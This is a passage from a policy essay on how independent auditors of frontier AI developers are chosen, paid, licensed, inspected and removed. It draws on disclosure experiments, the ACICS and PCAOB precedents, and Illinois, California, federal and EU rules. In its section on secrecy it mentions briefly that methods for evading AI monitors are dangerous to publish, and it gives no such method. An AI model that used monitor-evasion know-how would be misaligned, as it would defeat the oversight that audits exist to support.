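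Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested both possibilities in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students acting as estimators guessed the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately, and others if the estimator guessed high. Estimators learned about the second incentive in half of the cases where it applied.

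| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | About $16 | About $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers raised their suggestions by about $4 when they knew the estimator had been warned, and estimators did not discount enough to make up for it. With disclosure, estimators earned less and advisers earned more.

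In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers found evidence that some advisers exaggerated after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expected the listener to discount what they said. Disclosure also seemed to make biased advice feel more acceptable, since the listener had been warned.

This experiment differs from an AI audit in important ways, because the advisers were students with no professional rules to follow or reputation to protect, and the estimators had few ways to check advice about a jar of coins. When an auditor publishes evidence, specialists can check it for exaggeration. The experiment is therefore better evidence about auditors who publish little beyond a conclusion and a list of conflicts of interest.

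Later experiments found conditions under which disclosure does more good:

- Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could also punish the adviser.
- Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict in the first place. Those who knew they would have to disclose it more often turned it down, and then gave better advice.

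Disclosing a conflict can create another problem when advice is given face to face. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A board committee that questions an auditor in person might feel this pressure, though few readers of a published audit will ever meet the auditor.

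These results favour disclosing conflicts before the audit starts, to a body that can appoint someone else. An auditor who is discussing a job with the developer could then drop either the talks or the audit. Once the report is out, a reader who learns of the talks can't work out how much to adjust a finding that "the risk is low". Publishing conflicts is still worthwhile because it keeps readers better informed and gives auditors a reason to avoid them.

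### When secrecy is justified

Some findings are dangerous to publish in full. A working method for evading a monitor could help an attacker, and Apollo Research says its own research might pose risks in the wrong hands. Published test questions can also end up in training data, which ruins the test. Auditors also have to keep information confidential to get access. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

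Protecting commercial secrets is harder to judge as a reason for withholding information. If AI is doubling the speed of a company's research, the best evidence will often be a description of how, which is what its competitors want. Publishing that description could also speed up a race that worries the evaluators. McCandlish's argument is therefore serious, but developers could use it to justify hiding almost anything informative about how AI speeds up their research. The argument is much weaker when a developer wants to hide how often its monitoring fails, because rivals would learn little from a percentage alone.

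An outside referee could decide disputed cases. METR has done something like this for redactions in Anthropic's own reports, because it could read the removed text. METR (2025) found the cuts in one report justified on balance and accurately marked. METR (2026) reviewed five cuts in a later report and noted that one, labelled as intellectual property, contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. METR still thought that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without helping the public much.

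METR can't referee Anthropic's cuts to METR's own work, and it relies on Anthropic for access. A retired judge with technical advisers, or a government body, would be more independent. The referee would need to read the full text and decide within a fixed time, perhaps ten working days. Without a deadline, a developer could use the procedure to delay publication until after a release.

Readers also need a notice wherever material is removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* promised a qualified summary statement when redactions affected its conclusions. But METR admits that it had to judge which redactions did, and that it allowed some interesting supporting details to be removed without notice. Marking every cut with its length and a reason would remove the need for that judgement. A mark would occasionally reveal that a secret exists, so the referee could allow an unmarked cut in rare cases.

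A government could receive the unredacted report even when the public can't. Officials could check whether a developer's stated reasons for the redactions were true, and they could compare developers, which an auditor bound by several confidentiality agreements may be unable to do. Spies would target the copy and it could leak, so the state would need to store it securely and limit who could read it. Illinois already plans such precautions for developers' reports on the internal use of their models.

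It also matters who publishes the report. If the auditor does, the developer can't obscure the findings with a flattering summary or time the release to avoid attention. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for information only, and made small corrections. An Illinois auditor could work the same way if the law required the auditor to publish its report, with any cuts the referee had allowed, and the developer to publish its response.

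## Licensing, inspecting and removing auditors

Most rules on auditor independence can be broken without anyone reporting it, because the people who gain from breaking them are often the only witnesses. For example, a developer forbidden by law to pay its auditor more for a favourable report could make an unwritten promise of consulting work next year instead. Nobody else would know about the promise, and neither side would have a reason to report it. Someone therefore has to examine auditors' work without waiting for a complaint, and needs the power to stop a bad auditor from working.

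In the fee model, an inspector raises *p*, the chance that someone exposes a false clean report. In the invented example, *p* was 10%, and exposure had to cost the auditor $100 million to make honesty more profitable. If an inspector also re-examines half of all audits and catches 60% of the false reports among them, the chance of exposure rises to 37%, and the loss needed to deter a false report falls to about $27 million. A small auditor worth $30 million could lose that much, but only if exposure put it out of business.

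### How ACICS lost its recognition twice

The US Department of Education already has this power over accreditors, which must renew their recognition at least every five years. Department staff check each accreditor against federal criteria, a committee of outside advisers makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides. An accreditor can appeal the decision to the Secretary of Education and then go to court.

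In June 2016, about a year after Corinthian Colleges collapsed, the staff recommended ending ACICS's recognition, and the advisers voted ten to three to agree. ACICS had failed to enforce its own standards and to verify colleges' claims about graduates' jobs. The senior official ended its recognition in September after concluding that ACICS could not fix so many faults within the 12 months the rules allow. The Secretary, John King, upheld the decision in December.

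ACICS sued, and in March 2018 a federal judge ruled that the Department had ignored tens of thousands of pages of ACICS's evidence and told the Department to reconsider. Betsy DeVos, who was Secretary by then, restored ACICS's recognition in April and confirmed it in November, after finding that ACICS met 19 of the 21 criteria in dispute. Yet her own staff reviewed a separate application from ACICS that year and found that it failed 57 criteria. The extra evidence may explain part of the reversal, but the change of administration probably explains more.

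ACICS then lost recognition a second time, partly because of its reviews of Reagan National University and Virginia International University. The advisers voted 11 to one against it in March 2021, an official ended its recognition in June, and the Department rejected its appeal in August 2022. The Department mainly objected that ACICS monitored colleges poorly and could not show that its evaluators were competent. ACICS had accredited Reagan National in December 2017, a year after first losing recognition, so that loss had evidently not made its reviews careful.

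The process took six years. An AI auditor could sign a dozen reports in that time, which is a good reason to let an overseer suspend an auditor, or limit it to existing clients, while a case continues.

### When oversight becomes political control

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on college accreditation. It directed the Department of Education to hold accreditors to account, if necessary by ending their recognition, both for poor performance and for requiring what it described as unlawful discrimination in the name of diversity. It also called for more attention to students' results and to intellectual diversity among teachers, and for the Department to recognize new accreditors and make it easier for colleges to switch between them.

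Some of this addressed real faults, since accreditors had seldom acted on poor student results. But in June 2025, the Department told Columbia University's accreditor that Columbia had broken civil rights law in its treatment of Jewish students and so no longer met the accreditor's standards. The accreditor issued a warning to Columbia within weeks. Whether or not the Department's finding was right, the government had put Columbia's student aid at risk without the hearing that civil rights law requires before the government cuts off aid directly.

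The Department's new rules, which take effect in July 2027, will also make it easier to replace an accreditor that displeases the Department, so a threat to the accreditor's recognition will be more credible.

A government that licenses AI auditors could use that power to put pressure on a developer that has criticised it, or to protect one whose models its military uses. The danger is smaller if the law lists the grounds for removing an auditor, requires the overseer to publish its reasons and gives the auditor a quick appeal to a court.

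### What the accounting regulator does

After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. Firms must register with the PCAOB before they can audit a listed company. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, through a committee of independent directors, and the PCAOB tries to make auditors behave well despite this.

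The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, based on their market value. Its 2025 budget was about $400 million. Neither auditors nor any single company can cut that budget by complaining.

Every year the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. In 2024, they found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits they examined, down from 46% in 2023. These figures overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors mostly pick risky ones, and an audit with too little evidence may still have reached the right answer. But an outsider could not have told from the signed opinions which ones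 lacked support.

Some evidence suggests that inspection improves audits. Several countries used to bar the PCAOB from inspecting local firms that audited companies listed in the US. Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. He found no such gap before inspections began, which makes it less likely that other differences between the countries explain the result.

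The PCAOB can fine a firm, order it to change its procedures, bar individuals or cancel its registration. In 2024, it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million over widespread cheating in internal training exams and false statements to investigators. Penalties short of cancellation matter when a regulator can't do without a firm, as with the four largest accounting firms and probably with any competent auditor of frontier AI.

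The inspectors have conflicts of interest too. In 2019, KPMG's US firm paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from PCAOB employees, including one who had moved to KPMG and another who wanted a job there. An AI inspectorate would hire from the same small pool of experts that auditors and developers use, so it would need its own cooling-off rules.

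The PCAOB is also exposed to political pressure. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its board, approves its budget and can dismiss its members. New leaders at the commission replaced the PCAOB's chair in 2021 and in 2025. The House voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the commission, but the Senate dropped the plan.

### Illinois requires audits but does not oversee auditors

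The Illinois law (Public Act 104-0538) requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the results may not affect whether the auditor is paid or how much.

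The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but it is less clear that a commercial partnership does. Yet Accenture's business with Anthropic probably gives Accenture more reason to be lenient than a few shares would.

The Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", but no official checks this in advance. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to have an audit, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that signs a false report, and it gives officials no power to inspect auditors or bar them from further work. Officials would have to rely on general laws, such as those against fraud, which usually require proof of intent.

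From 2027, Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act. If legislators added inspection of auditors to the state's duties, this levy could pay for it, much as fees on listed companies pay for the PCAOB.

### California has a registry and a separate designation

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, the state's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

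Getting onto the registry looks easy. The auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, its certifications, a description of its services, and its standard procedures, along with the basis for any claim that they are accurate. The law requires audit teams to be competent but does not require an exam or trial audit.

Its rules on conflicts are stricter. Besides limiting job moves, it bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from accepting an audit if a financial, business, employment or other tie "would reasonably be expected" to impair their independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not by itself count as such a tie. The word "business" makes this broader than the Illinois rule, and an auditor with a large commercial partnership with the developer would have trouble satisfying it.

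According to the text published by CalMatters, anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency may then investigate. It can remove an auditor from the registry after giving the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and it can refer the case to the attorney general. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates instead.

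A system that relies on complaints will probably catch harsh auditors more often than lenient ones. The auditor has to give its report to the developer, but the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. A developer has reason to complain about a harsh report but will keep quiet about a flattering one. The people most likely to report leniency are the auditor's own staff. The law protects them from retaliation and requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, so an investigator would have records to examine.

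The companion law, SB 813, creates an optional designation for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk, which it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, the agency must write criteria for granting the designation and procedures for suspending or ending it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists what those procedures have to consider:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
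- false statements in applications, reports or disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate records;
- conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO depends on the company for its operations or management. Each IVO must report relevant changes to its funding every year, but the agency doesn't have to inspect its audits. No developer has to hire an IVO, so losing the designation would hurt an auditor only if customers or courts valued it.

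Early versions of the bill would have made the designation much more valuable. One would have let a developer use certification as a defence against claims that its AI had caused injury or damage, and a later one would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. This was a sensible change, because a certificate that protected a developer from lawsuits would be very valuable even if the auditor had done little checking.

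The state agency has to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Colleges similarly help write the standards that accreditors apply to them. The parallel is only partial because the agency, not the companies, makes the final decision. The agency should still publish what each company asked for.

### The federal draft and the bill that followed

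In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill for comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Under the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the director of a centre in the Commerce Department would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The director would write detailed conflict-of-interest rules, and IVOs would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry.

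The draft has the strongest oversight of any of these AI rules. The IVO would send its reports straight to the director, who could also demand the supporting material. The director could back-check an earlier finding by ordering an extra audit to reproduce it. If an IVO learned that one of its favourable findings no longer held, it would have seven days to report this.

The director would have to revoke an IVO's licence if, for example, the IVO had lost its independence, its methods had become obsolete, or models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe. The last ground gives auditors a strong reason to avoid false clean reports, but an honest auditor could also lose its licence for missing a fault that nobody could have found. Under the draft, protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Officials could disagree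 widely about whether a model meets that test, so the political pressure that accreditors face could influence the decision.

The draft would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had audited. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. There is a decent case for some protection, since no small auditor could pay for a disaster and many might refuse the work. But in the fee model, this protection reduces *L*, the auditor's loss from exposure, and the licence becomes the main thing the auditor could lose. The draft bans auditors from knowingly misrepresenting facts, but it fines only developers.

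The licensing scheme and a ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development would both expire after three years, leaving inspectors barely enough time to see whether early audits had been accurate.

Congress has not passed any of this. The sponsors moved the parts on frontier AI into a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill keeps federal licensing and oversight of IVOs, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). A co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and, after the attack on Hugging Face, additional rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). OpenAI endorsed the bill's independent audits that month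 (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

Saxena (2026) noted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. Smith (2026) forecasts in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterm elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws.

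### Virginia and the European Union

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study how the state could license IVOs, through either an existing agency or a new one, and to make recommendations. Legislators could have a bill to consider in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the Illinois and California bills.

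Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release.

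Companies choose their own evaluators, and no European body licenses or inspects those evaluators. But the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that hired a lenient evaluator could therefore face a second evaluation by someone it did not choose. This may be a better safeguard than a registry if the Commission uses this power often enough that companies expect it.

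### The rules compared

| Rules | Who appoints the auditor | Payment | Conflicts of interest | Inspection of auditors | Removal of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer may pay; no result-based fees | Neither may have a financial interest in the other | None | None |
| California registry (AB 1405), from 2029 | Developer | Reasonable fee allowed | No ties likely to impair independence; no review of own work; limits on job moves | Only after a complaint | From the registry, after notice |
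| California designation (SB 813), criteria due by 2028 | Developer, if it wants an IVO | Market rate allowed; no result-based fees | No operational or management dependence | None required; IVOs report yearly | Suspension or loss of designation |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Left to later rules | Independence from the AI industry; funding disclosed | Director can see evidence and order repeat audits | Compulsory on listed grounds |
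| EU code | Developer | No detailed rule | Evaluator must be independent | None | None |
| PCAOB, for company accounts | Company's independent directors | Company | Detailed limits on shares, jobs and other services | Every one to three years | Fines, bans or loss of registration |

In every row of the table, the assessed company or its directors choose the auditor. Legislators have mostly tried to control who may audit and on what terms, while still letting the developer choose the auditor.

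### Standards that nobody enforces

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. A small evaluator can point to it when a developer offers worse terms, and readers can see which conditions an evaluation met. But evaluators fill in its checklist themselves. An inspector who compared METR's checklist for its autumn assessment of Anthropic with METR's disclosure of one evaluator's talks about a job would have noticed the gap between them, and could have changed the checklist question for all evaluators.

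*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes broader rules. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to observe cooling-off periods, limit their dependence on any one client, disclose financial relationships and use standard terms of engagement. Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for an auditor that asks for less. These are good rules, but an auditor could adopt them all and still break one without telling anyone.

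Voluntary standards may still become enforceable. SB 813 directs California's agency to consider existing standards, including those written by AI auditors, when it decides who qualifies as an IVO. If the agency borrows from AEF-1, it should add the missing questions about recent and future jobs, because it would be regulating the evaluators who wrote the standard.

### Whether it is too early to license auditors

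Opponents of AB 1405 argued in 2025 that AI auditing was too immature to regulate. The Illinois law illustrates this concern because it requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In accounting, that phrase refers to a definite set of rules, but AI safety has no equivalent. The best-known US framework for managing AI risk, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary and was not written as a pass-or-fail test for frontier developers.

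Licensing without standards could do harm. Officials who can't judge how well an auditor tested a model may instead check whether the auditor filed the right forms, much as ACICS's reviewers recorded login procedures at Virginia International University while missing the plagiarism. Established firms might also persuade the licensing body to require methods that only they can afford. Customers may then mistake registration for proof of quality, even though California must state on its website that it is not an endorsement.

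Several of the most useful rules can be enforced without agreement on how to test a model. An official can find out whether an auditor owns shares in a developer, kept its evidence or was promised more money for a good result. An inspector can also check whether the evidence in the file supports the report's conclusion. Auditors often have criteria to work from, because developers publish safety frameworks and Illinois will require them to follow theirs. However, a developer can write an undemanding framework and pass easily.

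Financial audits also became mandatory before auditing standards were complete. Congress required independent audits of companies selling shares to the public in the 1930s, when auditors generally did not have to check that a client's inventory existed. In 1938, investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company with audited accounts, had invented about $19 million of its assets, including much of its inventory. The profession made inspection of inventory a standard procedure the following year.

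That history supports starting before the standards are complete, but it also shows the drawback, since investors had relied for years on audits that missed something fairly basic. AI auditors will make similar mistakes. An inspector who sees many audits can spot a repeated mistake and require every auditor to correct it, which is harder when only one auditor and one developer see each report.
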